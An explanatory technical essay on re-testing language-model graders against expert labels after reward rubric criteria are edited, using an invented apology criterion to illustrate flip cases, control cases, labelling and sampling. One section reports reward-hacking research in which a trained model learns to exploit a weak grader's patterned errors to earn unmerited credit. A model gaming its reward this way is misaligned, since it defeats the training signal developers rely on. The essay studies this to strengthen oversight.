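# Re-validating language-model graders against expert labels after a reward rubric is edited

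## Why editing a criterion means testing its grader again

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, the response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A program can score arithmetic or computer code by checking the answer. No such program exists for a medical explanation or a polite refusal, so developers increasingly use a second language model, called a grader (many papers prefer "judge", "verifier" or "autorater"), to identify which written conditions, or criteria, the response meets. The full list of criteria, with any examples and scale, is a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list semantic drift among the factors that affect this method's reliability, since rubrics are written in ordinary language.

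Developers rewrite criteria when a policy changes or the existing wording lets bad responses through. The grader's earlier test results then apply only to the old wording. Re-validating the grader means comparing its verdicts under the new wording with expert labels, which are verdicts from people qualified to apply the criterion.

### From criterion to reward

The grader receives the user's request, the response and one or more criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion. A formula then turns the verdicts into one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one:

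$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not. The weight $w_k$ is positive for something the developers want and negative for something they do not, and the reward $R$ lies between 0 and 1. If a criterion has weight 2 in a rubric whose weights add up to 10, changing the verdict on it moves the reward by 0.2. That can matter a good deal in group relative policy optimization, a common training method that compares several responses to the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Fan and Yoon (2026) point out in *MetaRubric* that correcting one mistaken award can move a response across that average.

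An older system shows the parts in more detail. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted OpenAI's chatbot to refuse unsafe requests in a fixed style and to stop refusing safe ones. They broke the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, each a yes/no statement about a response, such as "Response contains a short apology." For a flat refusal of, say, a request for malware, the rules required the apology and a statement of inability to help, and ruled out judgmental language. A grader read each proposition with a few examples and answered yes or no, and the system took the probability of "yes" as a feature $\phi_i$ of the request $p$ and the response $c$. The total reward was

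$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness. Some further features combined several propositions into classes such as "ideal" or "disallowed". To set the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated four responses of known rank for each request and adjusted the weights until the better response in each pair led by a margin.

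All this depends on the grader judging the propositions correctly, so the researchers built a gold set, a collection of expert-labelled responses for testing a grader. They labelled 518 responses by hand, marking each proposition true or false. The chatbot should comply in 268 of these cases, refuse flatly in 132 and refuse with sympathy in 118. They ran the grader over the set, looked at its mistakes, rewrote its prompts and ran it again. Mean accuracy was 43.8% with the smallest grader, 68% and 75% with the two middle sizes, and 93.6% with the largest. These figures probably overstate accuracy somewhat, because the researchers had tuned the prompts on the same gold set. The differences between graders still affected the reward. On requests that the chatbot should have answered, a reward built on the smallest grader ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 32.7% of comparisons, compared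 with 1.5% for a reward built on the largest.

Accuracy varied widely around the mean. The largest grader was right about insulting language 99.2% of the time, about a short apology 90.9% and about full compliance 82.9%. Larger graders were not always more accurate. On whether a refusal contained additional content, the smallest grader scored 91.7%, the two middle ones 8.2% and 10.1%, and the largest 88.8%. Each accuracy figure therefore applies only to one grader and one wording, and a developer cannot use it to predict how the same grader will do on a rewritten proposition.

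### Why the second test is easy to skip

Language-model graders are attractive partly because they are easy to edit. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the grader as a fixed language model and says that developers can update the rules quickly, without extensive retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two graders that anyone can download, contrasts them with older safety classifiers. Those classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples and never saw the policy itself, so changing the policy meant training them again. Retraining was slow, but it forced somebody to produce examples of what the new policy required. A grader that reads the policy when it judges needs no new examples to start work. OpenAI reports that reasoning helps such models apply newly written policies. That may well be true on average,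 but it doesn't show whether a grader applies a particular edit correctly.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (October 2026) had a grader assess reports on the security of invented cloud systems with planted flaws. With the grader and the reports held fixed, changing the rubric's content moved the share of correct reports that passed from 2% to 100%. Swapping the grader for another moved it by only a few points, though this may not hold for other model families because all the graders were Claude models. The rubric's effect alone is reason to distrust an edited rubric until someone has tested it.

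Edits can also number in the thousands. Fan and Yoon's system rewrites criteria automatically during training, and in one run it revised 4,727 of the 10,448 criteria it took from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It accepts a revision only if agreement with a panel of reference graders improves on held-out responses and a separate review finds the meaning intact. This checks every edit, but against other models' verdicts rather than expert labels.

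### What an edit should do to verdicts

A flip case is a response whose correct verdict differs between the old and revised wording, and a control case is one whose correct verdict the edit should leave unchanged. Where flip cases occur varies from edit to edit.

A clarification states the same requirement in plainer words, so it should not change which verdicts are correct. Fan and Yoon give the example of a criterion that a response "considers the patient's location", which a lenient grader may mark as met when the response only remarks that guidelines differ between regions. If the criterion was always meant to require asking where the patient lives, rewording it as "asks for the patient's location" is a clarification. The new wording should change the grader's verdicts where they were wrong, but it may not. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifications written without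 human labels made graders agree more with one another but no more with people.

When a threshold moves, the flip cases lie between the old value and the new one. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) cut a limit on keeping data from 90 days to 30. Keeping data for 60 days flips from acceptable to unacceptable, while 14 days is acceptable under both limits and 120 days under neither. One of the two outputs of the paper's small classifier still passed all six actions that the new limit forbade. The threshold can also be qualitative. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), the same image is acceptable under a policy that considers context and unacceptable under a stricter one for families. An edit can also replace a numerical threshold with a qualitative one. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), the developers of an educational product had a criterion against excessive praise that fired whenever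 a response contained three praising phrases close together. They replaced the count with a requirement that the fault be unambiguous and dominant. An ordinary friendly answer with three such phrases should then pass, but real flattery should still fail.

Adding an exception to a criterion changes the grader's verdicts only on responses the exception covers. *PReMISE* (2026) repairs criteria using a fixed list of edit types, including a similar one called the "applicability gate", which sets a condition for when a criterion applies at all. In one example of such an edit, Asgari and colleagues had a model use human labels to rewrite ten checks for unsupported statements, and the new text excused paraphrase, light inference and slips in peripheral detail. Of 56 responses that human annotators had judged faithful to their sources, the grader passed 24 before the rewrite and 40 after it. The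 net gain of 16 came from 18 new passes and 2 new failures. *RubricWorld* (2026) counts the errors an edit corrects separately from those it introduces, because a net change in accuracy combines the two.

If a response broke only one rule, deleting that rule should turn its failure into a pass. *LPG* (2026) tested this on three models by removing only the rules that an unsafe sample had violated, and the models changed their verdict to "safe" in 64%, 82% and 36% of cases.

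Changing the scale creates a different problem, because the old labels no longer have the same form as the new verdicts. If "met or not met" becomes a score from 1 to 5, the responses should stay in the same order, but someone has to decide which score counts as a pass. That decision can strongly affect the results. Under a generic five-point scale with a pass only at 5, three graders in Asgari and colleagues' test passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the same correct reports. When the scale was applied to specific hand-written checks, with a pass at 4 or above, 95.8% of correct reports passed, the same share as with yes/no answers.

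### The apology example

The following example is an invention, and it recurs in later sections. A rubric for refusals contains this criterion:

> A refusal contains a short apology.

The developers come to find the constant apologies tiresome, and revise it:

> A refusal contains a short apology only if the user has mentioned personal distress.

They mean that an apology is required if the user has mentioned distress and counts as a fault otherwise. The table gives the right verdict for each of the four possible cases under both wordings, along with the verdicts of two graders that make mistakes.

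| User mentions distress | Refusal apologises | Right verdict, old wording | Right verdict, revised wording | Grader still using the old rule | Literal reader of "only if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Yes | No | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met (wrong) |
| No | Yes | Met | Not met | Met (wrong) | Not met |
| No | No | Not met | Met | Not met (wrong) | Met |

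The correct verdict flips in the two cases without distress and stays the same in the two with distress, which serve as controls. A grader that reads the revised criterion literally is logically correct, because "A only if B" means that A does not happen without B, not that A must happen whenever B does. A refusal without an apology therefore cannot break the criterion, even if the user is in despair. In that case (distress, no apology), a grader still using the old rule gives the right verdict only by accident, because it applies a requirement that the developers have just removed. The test needs both kinds of case, since the literal grader would pass a check on flip cases alone and the grader using the old rule would pass a check on controls alone.

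A grader might also read the sentence to mean that the criterion applies only when the user mentions distress. It would then pass the apology to an untroubled user, which the developers wanted to stop, but would grade the other three cases correctly.

### Three ways to fail

A grader can keep applying the old rule after its criterion changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing the meaning of a criterion reversed the grader's verdict in only 16.8% of pairs for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. The grader may have seen the familiar version of the criterion so often in training that a few added words don't change how it judges, or it may give the added words too little weight.

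A grader can also use the new text but interpret it differently than its authors intended. The wording may be at fault, as in the apology example, where "if and only if" would have expressed their meaning better. Re-validation measures how well the grader's judgments match what the authors meant, so it can reveal a badly written criterion as easily as a poor grader.

The grader can also change verdicts that the edit should not affect, for reasons unrelated to the criterion's new meaning. For example, a longer criterion might make it stricter about what counts as "short", so that it fails two-sentence apologies to distressed users that it used to pass. A grader that reads the criterion literally also changes the verdict on a control case, so a changed control verdict does not by itself show which failure occurred.

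The effect on training depends on which failure has occurred. Suppose the apology criterion has weight 2 out of 10, and two refusals to a user who shows no distress differ only in that one apologises. The developers want the plain refusal to score 1.0 and the apologetic one 0.8. A grader that still applies the old rule reverses these scores, so training strengthens the habit the edit was meant to remove, while the reward rises as it would in a healthy run. When the user is distressed, a grader that reads the new criterion literally gives both refusals 1.0, so this criterion gives training no reason to keep the apology.

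When a grader misreads an edited criterion, its errors fall on that criterion and all go in the same direction. Mahmoud and colleagues found that patterned errors like these are the ones a model learns to exploit. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share of newly earned credits that three stronger graders unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The most common single pattern was the grader giving credit when only one of a criterion's two requirements was met, and the revised apology criterion is meant to have two requirements. Grader errors do not always do so much harm. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compared a range of graders and found that the one that agreed most with strong reference models did not always produce the best trained model, although very weak graders could do damage. But they measured agreement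 over all criteria together and did not study which errors cause which outcomes.

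## Obtaining expert labels for the revised wording

The people who write a criterion rarely have time to judge hundreds of responses, so experts label the gold set for them. But the experts work from the same wording as the grader and can also misread what the writers meant. Re-validation therefore takes two comparisons. First, the writers label a few responses themselves and check the experts' labels against their own. The developers check the grader against the experts' labels only after that.

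*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of labellers. The people who write a content policy are its final interpreters. Trained specialists rank below them and label the gold set, and ordinary reviewers and language models rank lower still. Pinterest measures how often labellers agree with one another separately from how often they match the gold set. Labellers who agree closely with one another but often differ from the gold set may share a misunderstanding of the policy. The specialists can also share a misunderstanding, which only the policy writers' verdicts will reveal.

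For example, suppose the authors label one refusal of each of the four types under the apology criterion. If two experts both read "only if" literally, they agree with each other on all four refusals but with the authors on only three. Their agreement hides the misreading, and a gold set built from their labels would give a literal grader a perfect score. If instead one expert reads it literally and the other thinks the criterion applies only when the user mentions distress, each still matches the authors on three refusals, but they match each other on only two, which reveals the problem. The authors should write down their own verdicts before they see the experts', because a plausible misreading is easy to accept afterwards.

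Agreement between labellers can hide many errors. In *Beyond the Keyword* (Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers independently sorted 1,000 Arabic posts containing the word for anxiety into six categories and agreed on 511. Two of the paper's authors then checked those 511 against the written guidelines and changed the labels on 120 (23.5%). They moved 57 of these from the leftover category to "sociopolitical anxiety" under a rule about news reports. The guidelines had also mentioned news reports under the leftover category, which had led both annotators to the same label.

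Experts can get a difficult case wrong even when its label is right. In one task of the human audit for *PolicyShiftGuard*, annotators judged images under a policy without seeing the gold label. In another, they saw the label and judged whether the image, policy and label made a reasonable test item. They approved more items in the second task than they answered correctly in the first, because a small clause in the policy can change the right answer and readers miss it. One expert's low score on the authors' set may therefore mean only that the expert read too fast.

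### Which old labels survive

A label records a verdict on one response under one wording, and it remains valid after an edit only if the right verdict is still the same. Under the revised apology criterion, only labels on refusals to distressed users remain valid. The old labels record whether the refusal contained an apology, but nobody had reason to note whether the user was distressed, so someone has to reread every request to find out which labels are still valid. Any edit that adds a condition is likely to cause this extra work.

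The number of labels that go stale depends on the edit. *PrionNER* (2026) changed narrow rules while annotating medical papers on prion disease. For example, annotators at first left the word "brain" unmarked and later marked it as an anatomical location. A text search can find such cases. The effects of broader revisions are less predictable. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on guessing speakers' attributes from text, compared old labels with labels that experts had redone under refined guidelines. Agreement stayed high for "elderly" and "meat-eater" but was low for "child" and "serious", although the project had revised all four. The comparison covered only items already in dispute, so it overstates the change across the whole collection. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 50,000 posts, built by the social media company Xiaohongshu, in which 10,000 posts change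 label after a policy revision.

Relabelling everything is expensive, and *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) calls it often impractical for content moderation. Some developers have instead rechecked only disputed labels. For *CoPE* (2025), a small model for labelling content, they compared two sets of labels for the same material and reviewed only the disagreements by hand. *Digital Guardians* (2025) used a model to find doubtful labels in a test set of German reader comments. GPT-4o classified every comment three times, and three annotators blindly rechecked the 314 comments whose labels differed from its majority verdict. They agreed with the model in about 64% of cases.

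Both shortcuts save a lot of labour, but they are risky after an edit. If a grader still applies the old rule, its verdict matches the stale label, so nobody reviews the case. The stale label stays in the gold set and counts in the grader's favour. Also, rechecking only the labels that differ from a model's verdicts can raise the model's measured agreement but never lower it, even if every correction is sound.

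At Pinterest, specialists relabel the existing gold set under the new policy. Tian and colleagues call the difference between the old and new labels the "policy delta" and draw it as a flow of items from one label to another. They use it to show policy teams the effect of a change before anyone alters the moderation system. Developers can also use the delta to check how the experts interpret the revised wording before running the grader. If unapologetic refusals to distressed users move from "not met" to "met" on the apology criterion, the experts have taken "only if" literally.

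If relabelling every response costs too much, a reasonable compromise is to relabel those that the edit might affect, plus a random sample of the rest. Some labels in the sample will change even if the edit has no effect on them, because people are inconsistent. To measure this inconsistency in a single expert, Chrome for Developers' guide *Build an expert judge* suggests having the person blindly relabel a random 10% of the data a week later. If labels in the sample change much more often than they do in that test, the edit probably affects more responses than the developers thought.

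### Labelling blind and settling disagreements

Experts should see the request, the response and the revised rubric, but not the old label or the grader's verdict. Seeing the old label biases them towards the old rule, and seeing the verdict biases them towards the grader's reading of the rubric, which the test is supposed to examine. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) followed this procedure when it looked for errors in existing data sets. Two experts labelled the examples independently, in random order and without seeing the original label or the model's prediction, and then discussed their differences.

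Chrome for Developers also recommends a faster method in which a language model drafts labels and reasons and experts only correct them. This may be acceptable for a first gold set, but it is a poor choice after a rubric edit. If the model misreads the new wording and experts accept its plausible drafts, their labels will agree with a grader that makes the same mistake.

It is less clear whether to use the same experts as before. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) has the same people label again after each revision, which makes it easy to see whether the new text has resolved their earlier disagreements. But people who have applied the old apology rule to several hundred refusals may keep applying it out of habit. Pairing one experienced labeller with one newcomer would catch some of these cases.

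Two experts should label each response independently, then work out why any labels differ. One expert may have overlooked the sentence in which the user mentions a bereavement, which the two can correct between themselves. They may have understood "only if" differently. Or both may understand the rule but not know whether "it's been a rough week" amounts to personal distress, because the rubric's authors never specified what counts. The authors should settle questions about what the words mean or which cases they cover. If the experts settle them privately, the gold labels will follow a rule that the grader was not given.

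Majority voting hides these differences. Chrome for Developers advises taking the majority verdict of three or more experts once they agree well enough. On a panel of three, two experts who read the wording literally would outvote the one who understood its intended meaning. A lone dissenter may also have noticed something the others missed. In the discussions recorded by *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 69.3% of the changed labels went in the same direction, which the paper attributes to contradictions that some annotators had missed at first.

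Discussion often improves the wording as well. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 by discussion, refining the guidelines as they went, and a third annotator decided the other 10. They then applied the refined guidelines to the remaining posts.

Someone should record why each disputed label came out as it did. Ibrahim and colleagues did not record reasons for their 489 disagreements, so they could not say what had caused them. In 80 cases, the final label matched neither annotator. A further annotator later labeled 200 of the posts and matched the final label on 75.5% of those with a verified consensus on record, but on only 43.6% of those where reviewers had settled a dispute. Disputed cases are probably harder to begin with, but a gold set should still mark them so that developers can see whether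 a grader's errors fall on clear cases or on labels that another expert might reject.

### Criteria drift

The rubric writers' intention, treated as fixed so far, often changes because people work out what they want from a criterion by applying it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024).

In a tool called EvalGen, a language model suggests criteria for a task, and the user edits them and marks a sample of outputs good or bad. Meanwhile, the tool generates several checks for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for a grader, and keeps the ones that best match the user's marks. Nine practitioners with experience building language-model systems used it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. Most worked on the researchers' example, in which a model had to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned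 in a tweet.

Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that listed anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how many outputs did this, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Several people went back and changed earlier marks. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their previous marks. Participants also interpreted the same wording differently. Under a rule against hashtags, one wanted the whole of "#Nike" removed, while another wanted only the symbol removed.

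The study was small, the sessions were short, and the participants had volunteered because the problem interested them. They wrote the rule as well as labelling with it, so they were free to change it. Experts who label for somebody else lack that freedom, but their standards may drift in the same way without their telling anyone. In the proper-noun case, the participants loosened the rule to fit what the model usually produced. If the outputs come from a model in training, this kind of change could build the model's habits into the standard that is supposed to correct them. Authors should therefore ask of every proposed change whether the old rule was wrong or merely hard to satisfy.

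Labelling an edited criterion may thus lead to another edit, which may make the labels collected so far outdated, so it makes sense to begin with a small batch. The experts label it, the rubric's authors answer their questions and revise the text, and the experts label the batch again. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* reports that two rounds are usually enough. It describes freezing the text when agreement is satisfactory, and generally recommends a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.8. Agreement alone is not enough here, because two experts who both read the text literally would agree immediately. The experts should also match the rubric authors' verdicts on the flip cases and control cases.

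Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare them to legal standards that courts keep refining as new cases arrive. Even so, freezing a text only requires that experts and the grader work from identical words during one test. The annotators for *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a collection of labelled reports on clinical trials, refined their guideline over 132 abstracts and fixed it as version 1. After finishing the annotation, they made three further changes, including one about the word "or" in phrases such as "grade 3 or worse". They then revised their labels for 500 abstracts to match the new guideline, version 2. Pinterest likewise ties each label to an unchangeable version of its policy. Without such a record, a developer cannot tell which labels a later edit has made out of date.

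### Cases the rubric does not decide

Some disagreements remain after everyone has read the text correctly, because it does not determine an answer. One common cause is a conflict between criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to a question about getting to campus. Reply A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while Reply B picks one way and stays within 12 words. The rubric treats all four qualities as good but gives no weights for them.

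Let $x_k$ be 1 where A does better on criterion $k$, −1 where B does and 0 where they tie, and let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. A's lead over B then lies between

$$\underline{u} = \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w^\top x \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{u} = \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w^\top x .$$

The rubric supports A only if $\underline{u} > 0$, and B only if $\overline{u} < 0$. In the example, weights of 0.35 on each of A's strengths and 0.15 on each of B's give A a lead of 0.4. Reversing the weights gives B the same lead, so the rubric supports neither response. This ambiguity arises when a grader compares two responses, or gives one overall score, without fixed weights. A reward formula with a fixed weight for every criterion avoids it.

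Graders often pick a winner even when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues generated simple tasks in which a program could verify how each response did on five criteria. They showed GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, 200 pairs in which each response was better on at least one criterion, and presented each pair in both orders. When the instructions did not mention trade-offs, the model named a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the assumption about the criteria's relative importance that its choice depended on. When the instructions told it to withhold a winner in any conflict, it never named one. The researchers also changed the output format along with the instructions, so the new rule may not explain the whole difference.

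An explicit rule does not help if the grader misjudges the individual criteria. The same model, under the same kind of rule, judged pairs of ordinary chatbot answers on which four human raters had all seen a conflict between the criteria. It still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. In those 16, it had rated one answer at least as good as the other on every criterion, so it applied the rule correctly to assessments that differed from the raters'.

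A gold set that holds both criterion labels and overall preferences should take both from the same person, because people differ in how they score the criteria. Using only human ratings, Pan and colleagues predicted each rater's overall preference from criterion scores, naming a winner only when one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When they used the rater's own scores, 0.6% of 2,707 predictions were wrong, compared with 28.8% when they used the average of the other three raters' scores.

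A single criterion can also leave a case open. For example, an expert may find it defensible to label the user who has had a rough week as either in "personal distress" or not. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and show why asking for one label per case hides it.

Suppose that 40% of experts consider only "met" defensible for some refusal, 30% consider only "not met" defensible and 30% would accept either. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, "met" wins by 55% to 45%. If they all choose "not met" to be safe, "met" loses by 40% to 60%. The gold label changes even though the experts' opinions are the same. One can't infer those opinions from the votes alone, because 55% for "met" could also come from a group in which everyone considered only one answer defensible. Guerdan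 and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, one can recover the underlying opinions only if the instructions tell raters what to do when more than one answer seems right.

A grader may break such ties differently from people, and forced labels can then favour the wrong grader. The researchers compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. For toxic comments, the model that best reproduced people's decisions about what to filter came second to last when scored against forced labels. The model that came first on forced labels was 30% worse at those decisions. In the published conference version, which covers nine models, the largest loss is 31%. These results rest partly on simulation, because the existing data contained only forced human labels. The researchers assumed how often people would have accepted both answers, and varied that assumption over the range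 they had measured in the models. The size of the loss in a real project is therefore uncertain, but a loss can occur whenever people and graders break ties differently.

The researchers prefer to add a third option, "maybe", and instruct experts to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Without that instruction, some experts will use "maybe" for cases they have not thought through. If the scale cannot change, experts can mark every answer they consider defensible, and the developer can compare these sets with the grader's, though this takes more work from each expert. Where forced labels already exist, it helps a good deal to collect both a forced label and the full set of defensible answers for a small subset. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as full information. If only forced labels are available, the researchers advise comparing how votes are spread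 rather than the majority verdicts.

Every response still has to receive a numerical reward, including those that experts mark "maybe". The rubric's writers could define distress in the apology criterion more closely, but that would be a new edit, and the affected labels would have to be sorted again. Or they could leave the word vague and set a default, such as passing a refusal whenever either verdict is defensible. The default then has to appear in the rubric that the grader reads, and the gold set should record both the experts' "maybe" and the default verdict.

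## Choosing cases that reveal a misreading

Expert labels can expose a misreading only on responses where it changes the verdict, and there may be few of these. Suppose an edit changes the correct verdict on 4% of responses. A grader that ignores the edit but otherwise makes no mistakes agrees with the experts on the other 96%. A second grader that applies the new wording but errs at random on 5% of responses agrees with them on 95%. A developer who compared the two on overall agreement would choose the grader that still applies the old rule.

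A random sample of 100 responses contains about four flip cases on average, and has about a 9% chance of containing one or none. The experts would have to label 1,250 responses to expect 50 flip cases. If the edit affects only 1% of responses, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no flip cases.

Control cases can be just as scarce. In the apology example, flip cases are easy to find among refusals because most refused users have not mentioned distress. But a grader that reads "only if" literally misgrades only unapologetic refusals to distressed users. If 10% of refused users mention distress and the model apologises to 90% of those distressed users, the grader misgrades 1% of refusals.

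A useful test set therefore combines flip cases, control cases and boundary cases (those close to the line the criterion draws). A flip case can also be a boundary case. Flip and boundary cases are much more common in the set than in ordinary traffic, and the developers correct for this when they calculate overall agreement.

### Finding flip cases

The quickest method is to run the grader on a large batch of logged responses twice, once with the old wording and once with the new, and send the experts the responses that received different verdicts. *CoPE* used a similar method, "binocular labelling", to build training data.

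This method finds only the responses on which the edit changed the grader's behaviour. A grader that does not apply the edit returns the same verdicts before and after the edit, which looks the same as an edit with no consequences. The method would have missed most of the flip cases in the criterion-reversal test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*.

Developers therefore also need a way to predict flip cases without using the grader's verdicts. The CaseLaw moderation system, described in *Case as Judge* (2026), predicts them using keyword search and embedding retrieval, which finds texts with similar meanings. Moderators then inspect the results and update the labels. For the apology criterion, a keyword search would find "bereavement" but probably miss "it's been a rough week".

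Another option is to ask a model whether the user mentions distress and whether the response apologises in each refusal. A short program can then use the two answers to work out the right verdict under each wording. The prompt leaves out the words "only if", so the model cannot misread them. Its answers may contain errors, but they only affect which responses the experts label.

Comparing the predictions with the grader's behaviour sorts the log into four groups:

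| | Grader's verdict changed | Grader's verdict did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted to flip** | Grader probably applied the edit | Grader probably still applies the old rule |
| **Not predicted to flip** | Edit affected other cases, or the prediction was wrong | Ordinary control cases |

The experts should label some responses from every group, including the large one where no change was expected and none occurred. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a test of software-repair agents, took a similar approach. It compared a language-model judge with an automatic test script and had people check all 371 disagreements, along with 86 randomly chosen agreements. The reviewers upheld nearly all the agreements. They also sided with the judge in 366 of the disagreements, but they had read its reasoning first, which may have swayed them.

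### Minimal pairs

If a log contains too few of the cases that a test needs, developers can write the missing ones as minimal pairs, in which two cases differ in a single fact that changes the right verdict. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommended this for language tests in general, with the people who built a test slightly altering items from it so that each item's correct label changes. Adversarial examples instead alter the input to change the model's answer without changing the correct label.

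For the apology criterion, suppose a user asks for a colleague's home address. One version adds "my father died last week" and the other "my father moved last week", so they differ in distress but hardly in length. Pairing both versions with the same apologetic refusal, and then with the same plain one, gives two minimal pairs. For each pair, the table shows the verdict without distress first.

| Reading of the revised criterion | Apologetic refusal | Plain refusal |
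|---|---|---|
| What the developers meant | Not met, met | Met, not met |
| Old rule | Met, met | Not met, not met |
| Literal "only if" | Not met, met | Met, met |
| Criterion applies only to distressed users | Met, met | Met, not met |

Each reading produces a different pattern across the two pairs, so the results show which misreading occurred. The apologetic pair alone would not expose the literal reading. In practice, a developer would write several dozen such pairs about different requests, because a grader can get any one of them right or wrong by chance. Even a grader with a perfect score may fail on changes that nobody thought to write, so the score is only an upper bound on how closely the grader follows the criterion.

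Models can produce the pairs more cheaply. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite a response so that it should receive the opposite verdict on the same criterion. A second model compared the original with the rewrite in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if the second model reached the intended verdict both times. They then used the pairs to train small graders. Across six criteria, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") rose from 87.9 to 90.4.

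An auditor of this kind is risky in a test of an edited rubric. If it reads "only if" literally, it will treat the two plain refusals as equivalent and reject the pair that would expose a grader that reads the rubric the same way. Experts should decide which pairs to keep by labelling each member of a pair separately, without knowing which fact changed.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured what can go wrong when models check such pairs. Their pairs tested grammar, so the figures may not carry over to rubrics. Each pair had two sentences, one of which the test's creators had marked as acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of the 348 English pairs, and for 19 pairs, no more than half the judges chose the intended sentence. Tang and Qu tested whether a panel of three language models could find these bad pairs.

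The panel agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But it found only 11% of the bad pairs, while a single human judge found 47%. As in the 4% example, bad pairs were rare (5.5%), so a checker that approved everything would have agreed with the majority about 94.5% of the time.

The English estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 19 bad pairs, and the evidence against replacing human judges was a "weak pass" under the study's preregistered rule. In a larger Quebec French set with 112 bad pairs, the model panel found 39% of them and a single person found 50%. When the models rated each sentence separately, they caught more bad pairs but also flagged many good ones.

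Other language models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on pairs that people accepted but the screening model flagged than on pairs the screening model accepted. Deleting everything it flagged would therefore have made the test easier. A developer who uses a model to screen a gold set should send the flagged cases to experts instead of discarding them.

### Ordinary traffic and weighting

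Control cases should include a random sample of ordinary traffic, because an edit can change verdicts that nobody thought to check. Similarly, when Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how common rule-breaking content is, it sends a random subsample of each day's items to human reviewers (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, 2026).

Pinterest's expert-labelled gold set deliberately over-represents rare and difficult items. Tian and colleagues use a model to predict how likely each candidate item is to be in the gold set already, and give priority to the least likely. They also sort images into 256 clusters by content and measure how much the gold set's mix of clusters differs from that of live traffic. This comparison reveals missing subjects, but a gold set could match live traffic on every cluster and still contain no cases near a boundary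 that a rubric edit has moved.

An unbalanced sample gives a misleading overall score unless each label counts in proportion to the responses it represents. If response $i$ had probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample, its weight is $1/\pi_i$. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the grader's verdict on it is wrong and 0 otherwise. For a log of $N$ responses and a sample $S$, the estimated agreement on ordinary traffic is

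$$\hat{A} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose the log contains 10,000 responses, and the experts label 50 from each of the four groups described earlier. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Responses in log | Labelled | Grader wrong | Weight | Estimated errors in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to flip, verdict changed | 100 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Predicted to flip, verdict unchanged | 300 | 50 | 45 | 6 | 270 |
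| Not predicted to flip, verdict changed | 100 | 50 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Not predicted to flip, verdict unchanged | 9,500 | 50 | 1 | 190 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 91 | | 550 |

The grader is right on 54.5% of the labelled responses but on an estimated 94.5% of ordinary traffic. Results for flip cases need weighting too. Across the two groups that the developers predicted would flip, the grader is right on 50 of the 100 labelled responses, but the weighted figure is only 30% because most of the 400 responses in those groups belong to the one whose verdicts did not change. A developer should report the weighted figure for flip cases beside the one for ordinary traffic, since 94.5% alone could make the grader seem more reliable on flip cases than it is.

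The single error in the largest group accounts for 190 of the 550 estimated errors. If the expert mislabeled that response, estimated overall agreement rises to 96.4%. It therefore makes sense to collect more labels from this group than from the others and to check every apparent error in it.

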